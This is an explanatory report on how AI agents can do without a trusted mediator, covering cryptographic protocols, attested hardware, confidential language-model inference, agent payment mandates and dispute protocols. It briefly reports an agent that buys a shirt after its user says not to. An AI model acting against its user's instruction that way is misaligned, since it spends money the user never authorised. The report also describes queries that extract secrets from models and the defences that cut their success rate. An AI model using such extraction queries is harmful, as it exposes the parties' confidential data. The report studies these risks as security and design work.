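The mediator in the simulated market was part of the simulation, so it could not leak the agents' messages, favour one side or break its own rule. A real mediator could do any of these. In some games, agents can avoid the risk by doing the mediator's work themselves, using messages alone.

To implement a mediator with cheap talk, the players exchange messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody, then play the original game. Their actions must have the same probabilities as with the mediator, whatever private information the players hold, and no player may gain by departing from the protocol. For a mediator that only recommends actions, *On Unconditionally Secure Multiparty Computation for Realizing Correlated Equilibria in Games* (2013) calls this task secure sampling. The players draw a set of actions from the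 mediator's distribution, and each player learns only its own action.

### Two agents without a mediator

In 2000 the cryptographers Dodis, Halevi and Rabin showed how two players can make a mediator's draw themselves with encryption. Applied to the uniform draw at the loading bay, their method works roughly like this:

1. The first agent writes each of the three outcomes that avoid a blockage as a pair of instructions, one for each agent. It shuffles the pairs, encrypts every instruction with its own key and sends the list.
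2. The second agent, which can't read the list, picks a pair at random.
3. The second agent scrambles the encryption of the first agent's instruction, so that the first agent can't tell which pair it came from, and sends it back. The first agent decrypts it and learns what to do.
4. The second agent adds a secret random number to its own encrypted instruction, which some encryption methods allow without decryption, and sends that too. The first agent decrypts it, sees a meaningless number and returns it. The second agent subtracts its secret number and learns what to do.

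The draw is uniform as long as either the shuffle or the pick is random, so neither agent can bias the result by choosing non-randomly. The first agent could still cheat by encrypting three copies of the outcome in which it goes first, so it must give the second agent a zero-knowledge proof that the list is correct, which doesn't reveal the list's order. The second agent similarly proves that both instructions came from the same pair.

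The first agent learns its instruction before the second does, and might want to quit if the instruction is "hold back". *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) explains how the protocol deters this. If one agent quits, the other plays whichever action most limits the quitter's best payoff. At the loading bay, the other agent presses ahead, which leaves the quitter with at most 2, whereas continuing after "hold back" is worth 4. Quitting brings no gain in other games either, because obeying a recommendation from a correlated equilibrium is worth at least as much as the best reply to the other player's expected action, and that best reply is always worth at least the payoff under punishment.

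This threat is believable at the loading bay because the second agent gets 7 if the quitter backs down. In other games, the punishment may also hurt the punisher, and a quitter could bet that the other agent won't carry it out. Gradwohl and colleagues offer a variant in which every punishment is a Nash equilibrium. To decide who goes first, the first agent picks a random bit and sends a commitment to it, which hides the bit but prevents the agent from changing it. The second agent sends a random bit openly, and the first then opens its commitment. The first agent goes first if the bits match; otherwise the second does. A first agent that has lost could refuse to open the commitment, but it would then have to hold back and get 2, the same as it gets by losing.

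Their proof covers only mixtures of Nash equilibria, so it applies to the coin toss over who goes first, worth 4.5 to each agent, but not to the uniform draw, worth 5.

Both protocols rely on encryption that the other side can't break. Without that assumption, two players can't toss a fair coin by exchanging ordinary messages, because one of them can always force the result it wants. *A quantum protocol for sampling correlated equilibria unconditionally and without a mediator* (2011) makes this point and proposes quantum communication instead. Another option is a very simple mediator. Lehrer (1996) showed that a deterministic machine that takes a private input from each player and announces a public output can generate any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities.

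### Larger groups

With more players, the honest ones can check each other's messages and may not need encryption. Suppose one of four agents wants to split the secret number 5 among all four. It picks a random line that has height 5 at x = 0, such as 5 + 3x, and gives each agent one of the heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 11, 14 and 17. One height doesn't reveal the line, but any two do. If an agent later reports 20 instead of 14, the other three reports still fit one line, and no other line fits three of them, so the agents can identify the false report and recover the 5. If there were only three agents and they reported 8, 11 and 20, every pair of reports would fit some line, and nobody could tell which report was false.

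Agents can add and multiply numbers held in this form, so they can carry out the mediator's whole calculation, including its random draw, and then send each agent the pieces of its own recommendation.

Hiding a secret from c cheating players takes a curve of degree c, because c points aren't enough to determine the curve. The players can recover it from c + 1 reports if all are true, but they need 2c more if c of the reports may be false. That makes 3c + 1 reports, so n, the number of players, must exceed 3c. The requirement is higher in an asynchronous network, where a message can take any length of time. Players there can't tell a slow player from a silent one, so they have to act after hearing from n − c players, of whom c may be lying. Those n − c players must therefore number at least 3c + 1, which means n must exceed 4c.

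In 2006 Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern distinguished two kinds of cheat. Up to k players may collude to raise their own payoffs, and up to t more may do anything, because they are faulty or malicious or have aims nobody else knows. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) gives the thresholds for synchronous networks, where messages arrive in fixed rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) gives them for asynchronous networks. The last two columns show the smallest group that meets each threshold.

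| Network | Also required | Result | Threshold | k = 1, t = 0 | k = 2, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Nothing | Exact | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 10 |
| Synchronous | Punishment, known payoffs | Exact | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 8 |
| Synchronous | Broadcast | Approximate | n > 2k + 2t | 3 | 7 |
| Synchronous | Cryptography | Approximate | n > k + 3t | 2 | 6 |
| Synchronous | Cryptography, key directory | Approximate | n > k + t | 2 | 4 |
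| Asynchronous | Nothing | Exact | n > 4k + 4t | 5 | 13 |
| Asynchronous | Nothing | Approximate | n > 3k + 3t | 4 | 10 |
| Asynchronous | Punishment, known payoffs | Exact | n > 3k + 4t | 4 | 11 |
| Asynchronous | Punishment, known payoffs | Approximate | n > 2k + 3t | 3 | 8 |

In an approximate result, a player may gain a small amount by deviating. A broadcast channel guarantees that everyone receives the same message, and a key directory is a trusted list of the players' public keys.

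In these results, a punishment is a way of playing that leaves everyone worse off than in the intended equilibrium, even if up to k + t players refuse to join in. In the bar game, the other players could punish a cheat by all going to the bar. Everyone's cost would then be about 1, instead of the average of 0.175 under the best mediator. The players have to know the payoffs of anyone who might cheat, since otherwise they can't be sure that the punishment would leave a cheat worse off.

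The 2007 paper also proves that the synchronous thresholds are the lowest possible in general. Below them, there is always some game in which the players can't replace the mediator under the stated conditions, although they may be able to in others. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (2021) proves that n > 4k + 4t is also the lowest possible threshold in general for exact results in asynchronous networks.

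### Corrections to earlier claims

The economist Elchanan Ben-Porath claimed in 2003 that three players could replace a mediator if they had a punishment and only one of them might deviate. Abraham and colleagues confirm this for Nash equilibrium but show that his protocol can't work in general, because it always ends within a fixed number of rounds. In any such protocol, the threat of punishment stops deterring deviation at some point before the end. A protocol of random length avoids this and finishes quickly on average, but nobody can set a limit in advance. Abraham and colleagues also find a similar error in a two-player protocol by Urbano and Vila. The average length of a two-player protocol has to depend on the payoffs, and the average length of this one does not.

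Ben-Porath had also claimed a stronger result, for sequential equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out, such as destroying the world unless someone hands over a dollar. Sequential equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring every player to do its best at every point, even points the game should never reach. Ben-Porath published a correction in 2021 that works for four or more players. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* shows that four players are enough even without a punishment, whereas an earlier proof by Dino Gerardi required five. More generally, a group of n players can withstand k colluders if n > 3k in a synchronous network or n > 4k in an asynchronous one.

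The proof has to specify what colluders believe when something goes wrong. It assumes they believe that any other player who sends false messages sends them only to the colluders. They therefore expect the rest of the group to complete the protocol whatever the colluders do, and see nothing to gain by interfering.

Asynchronous protocols also need a rule for players who wait forever for a message. Abraham and colleagues consider two. In one, the game imposes a default move on anyone who never acts. In the other, each player leaves a kind of will, which an executor carries out if the talk never ends. A will can contain the punishment, which is how punishment lowers the thresholds in asynchronous networks. The executor is still a third party acting for the players, though it has much less discretion than a mediator.

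### What messages can't replace

A protocol of this kind can give each agent the right recommendation but can't make the agent follow it. It therefore replaces a mediator that only recommends actions, but not one that acts on the agents' behalf, so two agents in a prisoner's dilemma will still both defect.

The players also have to write the mediator's task as an exact calculation. They can't do that for "accurately labelled" until they agree on what the phrase means. The protocol can't check outside facts either. If a delivery agent falsely reports an urgent load, the others will correctly compute a recommendation from the false report. Only a rule that gives the agent no reason to lie, as in a communication equilibrium, can prevent this.

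Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that even where the method works, the players have to trust their private channels and, in some cases, the key directory. They suggest that people who want to collaborate over the internet may find these easier to trust than an intermediary. The thresholds also depend on a correct count of the players. In an open marketplace, one firm could register seven of ten agents under different names, and a protocol built to withstand two colluders would not protect the other three.

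### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that the owner of the machine cannot normally read or alter. It can run almost any program, including one that holds the keys to the agents' payments or accounts, so it can replace a mediator that acts for the agents as well as one that makes recommendations.

The parties need evidence that the machine is running the program they agreed on. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe how remote attestation provides it. A party sends the machine a fresh random number, called a nonce. The hardware computes a hash of the program, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code, and signs it together with the nonce:

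σ = Sign(Hash(code), nonce).

The signing key never leaves the hardware. The party checks the signature with the matching public key and compares the hash with the agreed program's hash. The nonce shows that the machine has not replayed an old answer.

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to the sale of an invention. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the inventor has shown it, the investor can use it without paying. In their proposal, each side sends an AI agent into the protected area, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor; otherwise, it deletes the session.

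Suppose the inventor could earn alone a fraction α of what the invention would be worth with investment. If the agents split the gain from trade equally, the inventor receives (1 + α)/2 of that value. For an invention worth $1 million with investment and α = 0.4, the inventor gets $700,000 instead of $400,000, and the investor gets $300,000 instead of nothing.

Cryptography alone would serve the investor less well. The inventor could use zero-knowledge proofs to prove chosen facts about the invention, but the investor would have to know which facts to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who obtains proof that a machine lifts 10,000 pounds on little gasoline. The machine is actually an elephant, which the buyer discovers only after paying.

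The hardware may also fail. To reduce that risk, the inventor can split the secret among environments run by different providers, so that k of them would have to collude to recover it. Suppose each provider's breach has an independent probability p of detection, and each colluder pays a penalty C if anyone detects any of the breaches. Collusion doesn't pay if

(1 − p)ᵏ ω/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] C.

With three providers, a 50% chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of $1 million, the arrangement protects a secret worth up to $21 million. This figure follows from the limit that Stephenson and colleagues use, but their derivation starts from a different inequality, in which colluders pay only if every breach is detected. On that assumption, the arrangement protects a secret worth only up to about $430,000. The probability of detection is also a guess, and some attacks on hardware may leave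 no trace.

Agents can also make mistakes when bargaining. Stephenson and colleagues give the buyer's agent a spending limit and let the seller's agent reject low offers. In one example, with inventions worth between 0 and 1, the buyer can expect to profit until payment errors reach 0.6, compared with 0.4 without a limit.

The agents also have to be willing to disclose the secret. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten language models to answer an investor's question about an invention, and another model scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.45 when the prompt said the agent was in a protected environment and 0.30 when it said the agent was not in one. If a tool then reported that attestation had failed, the average fell to 0.09, and every model disclosed less. If the tool reported success, the average hardly changed, at 0.47,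 but individual models varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure, while GPT-4o cut its own by 71%.

Bottazzi and Park conclude that models detect danger more reliably than they verify safety. But the score measures disclosure rather than belief, and a model might hold back as a bargaining tactic. Also, none of the agents was actually in a protected environment. Instead of leaving the decision to the model, a principal could use ordinary software to check the attestation and admit the agent only if the check passes, with instructions to disclose everything.

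### A language model that forgets

The program in the protected area can be a language model, which can work with information that nobody has reduced to a formula. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one as a confidential third party. The participants agree on a model, a prompt, the form of the inputs and a short list of permitted outputs. In one example, several research groups submit descriptions of their projects and learn only whether any of them are competing.

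The proposal has three requirements. The model must keep nothing from one session to the next. The system must let information out only through the agreed outputs, and participants must be able to verify this. The model must be good enough at the task and behave as the participants expect.

To help settle the dataset dispute, each side could privately tell such a model what terms they would accept, and the model would report only whether a deal is possible. Cryptography can compare two sums of money with little computation and without a language model, but it is much harder to turn a mixture of deadlines, discounts and future business into a calculation that cryptography can handle.

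Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. If the retailer could repeat the session with different demands, ten answers would be enough to find, to within a dollar, the largest refund the firm would pay on an $800 order. A model that keeps no memory of earlier sessions can't detect repeated attempts, so the software around it has to limit them.

Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check whether a colouring of a network gave any two connected points different colours. It was right only 35% of the time. The model is now old, and the prompt was confusing because it numbered the colours from 1 to 3 but used 0, 1 and 2 in its example. The model wrote correct code for checking the colouring more often than it answered correctly, which suggests leaving exact calculations to ordinary programs.

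Duddu and He built a working version with three small open models on Intel and Nvidia hardware. Running a model in a protected area does not stop it from revealing secrets in its answers. Queries designed to extract protected details from a private document succeeded 59% to 100% of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such queries and added another model to check each answer and rewrite any that leaked. The success rate fell to between 1% and 3%. The system also pads every answer to a fixed length, because the time a model takes can reveal the answer's length.

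An answer took 2 to 3 seconds to produce, the check added about 9 seconds, and a rewrite added another 29. Attestation added at most 0.13% to the running time of this task. By comparison, Duddu and He cite a purely cryptographic system that takes about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word, with a model of similar size.

The low leakage figures cover only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. In a negotiation, the secret may be the lowest price a seller would accept, or its urgent need for cash. The tool doesn't look for these, so the experiment can't show how well the system would protect them.

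Users of either system still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the chip's defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. Duddu and He leave these attacks outside their study. If the system uses a language model, users also have to trust the model's judgment. Attestation can prove which model produced an answer, but not that the answer is right or that the model is unbiased. Shumailov and colleagues note that a full check requires open code and model weights. But if the weights are public, one side can search privately before the session for wording that misleads the model.

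The retailer and the data firm could still have used such a system before the sale. They could have agreed on a model and a labelling guide, had the model check a random sample of the file's labels against the guide in a protected area, and released the file and the $800 only if it accepted at least 95% of them. Attestation would prove that the agreed test had run on that file. The two firms would still rely on the model to recognise an accurate label.

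## Records, evidence and the opening of a dispute

In the original dataset sale, the retailer and the data firm agreed on no such test, and someone now has to decide who gets the $800. Whoever decides needs to know who authorised each agent, what the two sides agreed, what the seller did, and whether that met the agreement. Each question calls for a different record:

| Question | Useful record | What may remain in doubt |
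|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the agent? | A permission that the principal signed | Whether the permission matches what the principal wanted |
| What did the parties agree? | The order and terms, with a fingerprint of their exact text | What a vague word means |
| What did the seller do? | A signed log and the delivered file | Anything the log left out |
| Did that meet the agreement? | The results of acceptance tests | Anything the tests did not cover |

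*The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce*, from the American Arbitration Association, which runs arbitrations, gives a similar list: who is behind an action, on whose behalf they are acting, what the terms were, and what authority the agent had. The list leaves out whether anyone did what they had promised. The new payment and contract standards for agents also record permission and terms much better than performance.

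### Who authorised the agent

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. It uses signed digital documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant, while a payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the payment companies. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent buys something while its user is away:

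1. The agent turns the user's request into limits, such as which shops it may use and how much it may spend. These form the "open" mandates.
2. A trusted screen, for example in a wallet app, shows the user the limits and collects a signature. The screen must run on ordinary code, with no language model involved.
3. The agent chooses the goods, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists them with the price.
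4. The agent signs "closed" mandates that approve this one checkout.
5. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase falls within the user's limits.
6. The merchant and its payment processor each return a signed receipt.

A user who is present at the checkout approves the final purchase directly instead of setting limits. In both cases the closed mandates contain a hash of the checkout, so nobody can later attach them to a different basket. The design assumes that the shopping agent might be an attacker, so ordinary code has to do all the checking.

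If a dispute follows, the decider recomputes the hashes and checks that each receipt matches its mandate. The documents then show what the user and each company saw. Version 0.1 of AP2 gives the example of an agent that picks blue shoes instead of red ones. If the user signed for a basket containing blue shoes, the signature is evidence for the merchant. If the agent bought them on its own, the decider can compare the purchase with the limits the user signed.

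AP2 also lets merchants rely on a list of trusted agent providers. When they do, the provider signs the mandate with its own key in place of the user's. The mandate then proves only that the provider vouched for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the user and the provider disagree about what the user asked for.

The agent may also misunderstand the request before anyone signs anything, or act outside the mandate system. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer has a valid order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The retailer may have accepted an access token that the user approved weeks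 earlier, while the instruction not to buy never left the provider's system.

Under AP2, a merchant should refuse a sale unless the agent presents a mandate that covers it. But card companies don't yet routinely exchange this information. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, a technical standards body for card payments, is developing a way for them to see what a consumer authorised. A bill introduced in the US Senate in July 2026 would generally require agents authorised to act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. Fortune notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across different companies' systems.

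For the dataset sale, the larger gap is that AP2 records almost nothing about the work itself. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines two limits for an open checkout mandate, the permitted merchants and the permitted items with their quantities. Developers can add other limits, but the merchant tests them against the checkout, before the data firm starts labelling. The merchant's receipt records whether the checkout succeeded, but not whether the goods arrived or were of good quality.

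AP2 also doesn't specify a dispute procedure, how long anyone must keep the records, or how a decider can obtain them. How the records are stored matters because a hash matches only if the data is exactly the same. According to AP2's *Implementation Considerations*, the parties should keep the mandates in their original encoded form, together with the details they disclosed. A company that saves only a readable summary may be unable to prove anything with it.

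Google has since contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for login standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's working group on payments. Mastercard contributed a companion system called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says that AP2 defines how people express and communicate permission, while Verifiable Intent turns that permission into evidence that others can check.

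### What the two sides agreed

The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol in June 2026 to preserve the terms of a deal. The buyer's agent downloads the seller's terms and computes their hash, which the protocol calls a fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches the one the seller quoted, the agent saves a copy of the terms and then pays. The payment record and the protocol's confirmation of settlement both include the same fingerprint.

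Suppose the data firm later produces terms that promise only "commercially reasonable" labels. The retailer can compute the fingerprint of its own saved copy and compare it with the one in the payment record. If they match, the retailer has the right version, and neither side has to trust the other's files. The match has to be exact, so the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 2* requires the seller to serve a byte-for-byte identical document. Nobody can reconstruct the text from its fingerprint, so the fingerprint is useless if both sides lose their copies.

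The fingerprint also covers only the document it was made from. If the two agents settled on "accurately labelled" in a chat and the terms document doesn't mention labels, the fingerprint can't prove that they agreed on the phrase. If the phrase is in the document, the fingerprint proves only that the parties used those words, which neither of them denies.

A seller can also state how disputes will be resolved. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* describes a field that gives the method, the jurisdiction, a contact for filing, and a link to the arbitration or mediation clause. The field can also include a fingerprint of the clause and a link to a provider's catalogue of services, so an agent can read the procedure before it commits. But this field is advisory. The protocol's *The Standard* requires a seller to publish only a link to its terms, so a seller can adopt the protocol without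 naming any dispute procedure.

The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* says the protocol makes an agreement provable but not enforceable. It lists Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors but reports no transactions. The association has a commercial interest in agents that can find and select an arbitration service, although the protocol's field for this can name any provider.

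### Opening a dispute

Neither of these systems takes the parties from a complaint to a decision. *ADRP*, the draft by Stone, covers that part of the process. It assumes that the seller's agent keeps a log in which every entry includes a hash of the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks all the later ones. A dispute then runs as follows:

1. Before using an agent, each principal signs an arbitration mandate that names a pool of arbitrators and the governing law. A principal may replace it, but not for deals already under way.
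2. When the seller delivers, the buyer has 72 hours to object if the deal is worth up to $1,000, and 14 days if it is worth more. Silence normally counts as acceptance.
3. An agent that notices a problem can send its principal a short flag. The flag has no effect on the other side.
4. The principal, or a delegate such as a compliance team, files the dispute and pays a fee.
5. The money stays in escrow while both sides submit evidence, which joins the same chain of hashes.
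6. Code or a panel of arbitrators settles the claim, depending on its type.
7. The escrow service releases the money to the seller, refunds the buyer or splits it.

The rule that only principals may file disputes stops a confused or manipulated agent from starting one on its own, but it slows the buyer down. If the file of reviews arrives on a Friday evening, the retailer's agent might find and flag the bad labels within minutes. But if nobody at the retailer files a dispute before the window closes on Monday evening, the data firm gets the $800.

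### Code or judgment

When filing, the principal has to choose one of nine types of claim:

| Claim | Settled by |
|---|---|
| The log or a signature fails verification | Code |
| The agent exceeded its mandate | Code |
| The agent's authority had expired or its principal had revoked it | Code |
| The timestamps are in an impossible order | Code |
| Data from an outside source contradicts the log | Code |
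| The work fails the acceptance criteria | Arbitrators |
| The criteria are missing, vague or contradictory | Arbitrators |
| The seller missed the deadline | Arbitrators, or code if the order states the deadline |
| The work matches the order but is unfit for the buyer's purpose | Arbitrators |

A dishonest buyer might describe a complaint about quality as a broken log to get an automatic refund. The software therefore has to compare each claim with its evidence and reclassify or reject any claim that doesn't match.

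Acceptance criteria can move some questions about quality from arbitrators to code. Stone's draft allows four kinds of check: a text pattern to search for, a structure the file must match, an agreed function that always gives the same result on the same file, and a note that a person must review the work. If the file passes every automatic check, code settles the dispute in the seller's favour. If there are no checks, or one requires a person's review, the dispute goes to arbitrators.

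A program can detect that a file has failed as easily as that it has passed, but the draft classes a failed check as a dispute about quality, which must go to arbitrators. Automatic checks therefore get an honest seller paid quickly, but an honest buyer has to wait longer for a refund. The rules also conflict when a file passes every check but the buyer says it is unfit for use, because one provision settles that dispute automatically and another requires arbitrators to hear it.

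The draft also requires each deployment to include a tool that converts plain English into checks, but doesn't specify how the tool should work. Stone expects that without a good one, code would resolve too few disputes for the system to be affordable on deals under $10. The tool could also misinterpret a request, as a shopping agent can when it drafts a mandate, and the retailer would then have a precise check that tests for the wrong thing.

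### How a ruling overrides the log

Arbitrators may decide that the seller should not be paid even though its log is accurate, so Stone leaves the log unchanged. The arbitrators sign a separate ruling that contains the log's final hash, and the software that controls the money follows the latest valid ruling instead of the log. If an appeal succeeds, the software follows the new ruling, and the log and the earlier ruling remain on record.

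Anyone with the records can check the result without an internet connection. A published function confirms that the chain of evidence is intact, that the arbitrator had authority on the date of the ruling, and that the signature is genuine. It then derives the instruction to the escrow service, so two honest users should always get the same answer. The function can't establish whether the arbitrators were right. It also checks only one signature, so it can't confirm how a panel voted unless the panel signs with a shared key that requires a majority.

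Stone illustrates the process with a small business whose agent books a $250 hotel room in Portland, Maine, instead of Portland, Oregon. The order didn't name the state or include acceptance criteria. The agent flags the mistake, the business files a dispute, and the panel awards $175 to the business and $75 to the hotel's side. That seems hard on the hotel, which supplied the room the buyer's agent had booked. The ruling could affect later disputes, since arbitrators must cite earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why they don't apply.

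### Letting agents file

Kotecha's draft, *Agentic Dispute Protocol*, lets agents file claims, answer them and submit evidence themselves. The retailer's agent could file on Friday night without waiting for anyone. But the dispute service sends its notices to the other side's agent and may issue a default judgment if that side misses the deadline, so a firm whose agent ignored a notice could lose before any employee had heard of the claim.

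In Kotecha's draft, the parties name a method in their contract, rather than having claims divided between code and arbitrators. For a measurable failure, they can choose an expert who establishes the facts and applies a formula fixed in advance. The draft's sample claim is for $5,000 because a service took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond, which server logs could show. For anything that needs legal or subjective judgment, the parties can choose arbitration, or mediation with arbitration as a fallback.

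The draft defines five types of evidence: system logs, contracts, communications, financial records and expert reports. Every item needs a hash, a trusted timestamp and the submitting party's signature. These show that nobody has altered the item since it was timestamped, but a log could still have been false when it was written. The decision comes as a data file for the agents' software and as a PDF for people, and a program can carry out the payment.

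### Status and use

Both drafts are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards and has endorsed neither draft. Stone works for SwarmSync.AI, which would choose the first pool of arbitrators under Stone's draft, and Kotecha works for Consulate, which runs a dispute service. Kotecha's draft has expired, and Stone's will expire in March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

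There is little evidence that anyone uses either protocol. Kotecha calls Consulate the "first production deployment" but gives no number of cases. The draft's sample directory lists an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but only to illustrate the format. Stone requires a 90-day trial before general release and allows release only if code resolves at least 60% of disputes. No ruling under either protocol appears to be public.

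Stone's draft is also outdated. It stores the acceptance criteria in a "cart mandate", which AP2, the payment system the draft builds on, replaced in version 0.2. The criteria would now fit well in the merchant-signed checkout, because AP2 lets developers decide what the checkout contains.

Another open question is whether principals will write useful criteria. Stone reports estimates of between 25% and 45% for the chance that a typical order would have enough of them. These estimates are guesses from a brainstorming session among nine agents, but they are low for something the whole design depends on.

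### The dataset dispute with a test

Suppose the retailer's order had specified that the file must have 20,000 rows and the right structure, and that a named reviewer must agree with at least 475 of 500 randomly chosen labels. Neither side should control the sample, since the seller could improve only the chosen rows in advance and the buyer could pick bad ones. After delivery, the agents could choose the sample by combining secret random numbers that they had committed to beforehand.

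The parties should choose the threshold carefully because a sample can be more or less accurate than the whole file. If 88% of the labels are right, as the retailer's check of 200 rows suggested, the file has almost no chance of passing. But a file that is exactly 95% right would fail about 45% of the time, and one that is 96% right would fail about 11% of the time. A data firm that expects to reach 95% should therefore ask for a lower threshold or a larger sample.

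The file arrives, and code confirms the number of rows and the structure. The reviewer agrees with 442 of the 500 labels, or 88.4%. The retailer's agent flags the failure, and the retailer files a dispute within 72 hours. The data firm points out in its defence that at least two of its three models agreed on every label. That no longer matters, because the order makes the reviewer's opinion the test. The panel only has to confirm that the agents drew the sample properly and that the reviewer's signed result is genuine.

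The panel still has to decide how much money to return. A file with 88.4% of its labels right is worth something, and a pass-or-fail test doesn't set a price for the shortfall. If the order had also reduced the price by $40 for every percentage point below 95, the panel would award $264 to the retailer for the 6.6-point shortfall and $536 to the data firm. If the reviewer had agreed with 480 labels, the file would have passed and code would have released the full $800 without a panel.

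### The dataset dispute without a test

If the order had asked only for "high-quality" labels, code could still confirm that a file of 20,000 rows arrived on time, but the retailer's complaint would have to go to arbitrators as a dispute over a vague order.

The retailer submits its list of 24 bad labels out of 200. If it chose the rows at random and judged them correctly, this is strong evidence that less than 95% of the file's labels are right, because a file with 95% accuracy would produce that many errors in fewer than one in 10,000 such samples. But the order did not require 95% accuracy. The data firm can reply that 88% is high quality for an $800 dataset, that agreement between models is a normal way to check labels, or that the retailer's agent used its own definition of each product fault.

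The panel has to supply the missing standard. It could look at what similar datasets cost, what other sellers promise, and what the agents wrote to each other before the sale. It could also follow the hotel ruling, in which the buyer bore 30% of the cost because it had written an ambiguous order. The retailer would then get $560 and the data firm $240.

On those figures, the retailer would recover more than twice as much for the same file with the vague order as with the tested one, so it would have less reason to pay for a reviewer next time. But arbitrators could apply a familiar rule of contract law and interpret the ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. They could then accept the data firm's reading of "high-quality" and release the full $800.

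## Who or what decides a dispute

The arbitrators could be lawyers, strangers drawn by lot, or language models. When the disputed sum is small, cost matters almost as much as accuracy, because neither side benefits from a $1,000 hearing about an $800 file. Online marketplaces had this problem long before AI agents did, and most of the experience of settling small disputes cheaply comes from them.

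### Online disputes between people

Online dispute resolution, or ODR, is negotiation, mediation or arbitration conducted mainly through software. Ethan Katsh ran an early trial for the auction site eBay. In the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*, he recalls that about 200 disputes arrived in the two weeks after eBay linked to his service in 1999. The number later grew to more than 60 million a year at eBay and its payment company, PayPal. Katsh thinks the first 200 probably took more human effort than the 60 million did. According to PYMNTS's *A People’s Court For Cyber Disputes*, 90% of the 60 million needed no human involvement.

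Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel describe the dispute resolution system as open to every eBay and PayPal user. According to slides from eBay, the first stage was "problem diagnosis", in which software gave the buyer and seller key information and told them what they could reasonably expect. A buyer whose parcel was two days late might learn that it was still on its way and drop the complaint. If this didn't settle the dispute, the buyer and seller exchanged messages and offers through the site. If they couldn't agree, the company looked at tracking records, photographs and messages, and decided whether to refund the buyer.

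Most complaints never reach the last stage, so the 90% figure measures how often they ended without staff stepping in, not how often the outcome was right. It includes buyers who gave up on good claims as well as those who got refunds.

Card payments have their own procedure, the chargeback. A cardholder complains to the bank that issued the card, often within 120 days, and the bank can reverse the payment under the card network's rules. The merchant can fight the reversal by sending evidence, such as a delivery record or a signed order, through its own bank. If the banks still disagree, the network decides, which can take months, and charges the loser a fee. The procedure relies on documents, and its best-known weakness is "friendly fraud", in which customers receive what they ordered and dispute the charge anyway. If the retailer had bought the dataset by card, its bank would compare the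 order with the two sides' statements, but nobody there would check the labels.

The European Union tried to offer ODR without controlling the money. Its platform passed a consumer's complaint to the trader and, if the trader agreed, to an approved dispute body. Online traders had to link to the platform. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), which closed it, reports that two to three million people visited each year, but that traders replied positively to only 2% of complaints, so about 200 cases a year went any further. Those figures imply roughly 10,000 complaints a year. The platform stopped accepting complaints on 20 March 2025, and the law behind it lapsed on 20 July.

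eBay could refund a buyer whatever the seller thought, because sellers accepted its rules in order to trade there. The European platform had to ask for consent after the dispute had begun, when a trader in the wrong had every reason to refuse. Firms that want disputes between their agents decided should therefore agree on a decider before the sale.

### An AI draft and a human award

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI Arbitrator in November 2025. At first it took only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses, as the association announced in *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). It now takes documents-only commercial cases too. Despite the name, a human arbitrator decides every case. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

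1. Each side submits a position statement, its evidence and the law it relies on.
2. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any mistakes.
3. It then produces a timeline and an account of the main issues, and the parties comment on them.
4. The human arbitrator edits the summaries of the issues, and the software analyses each issue for the arbitrator to comment on.
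5. The software drafts an award. The arbitrator revises it, signs it and issues it.

The parties can catch a misread invoice, but they never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they can't answer a bad argument in either before it reaches the arbitrator. According to *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, the association trained the tool on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 construction cases and had people calibrate it further.

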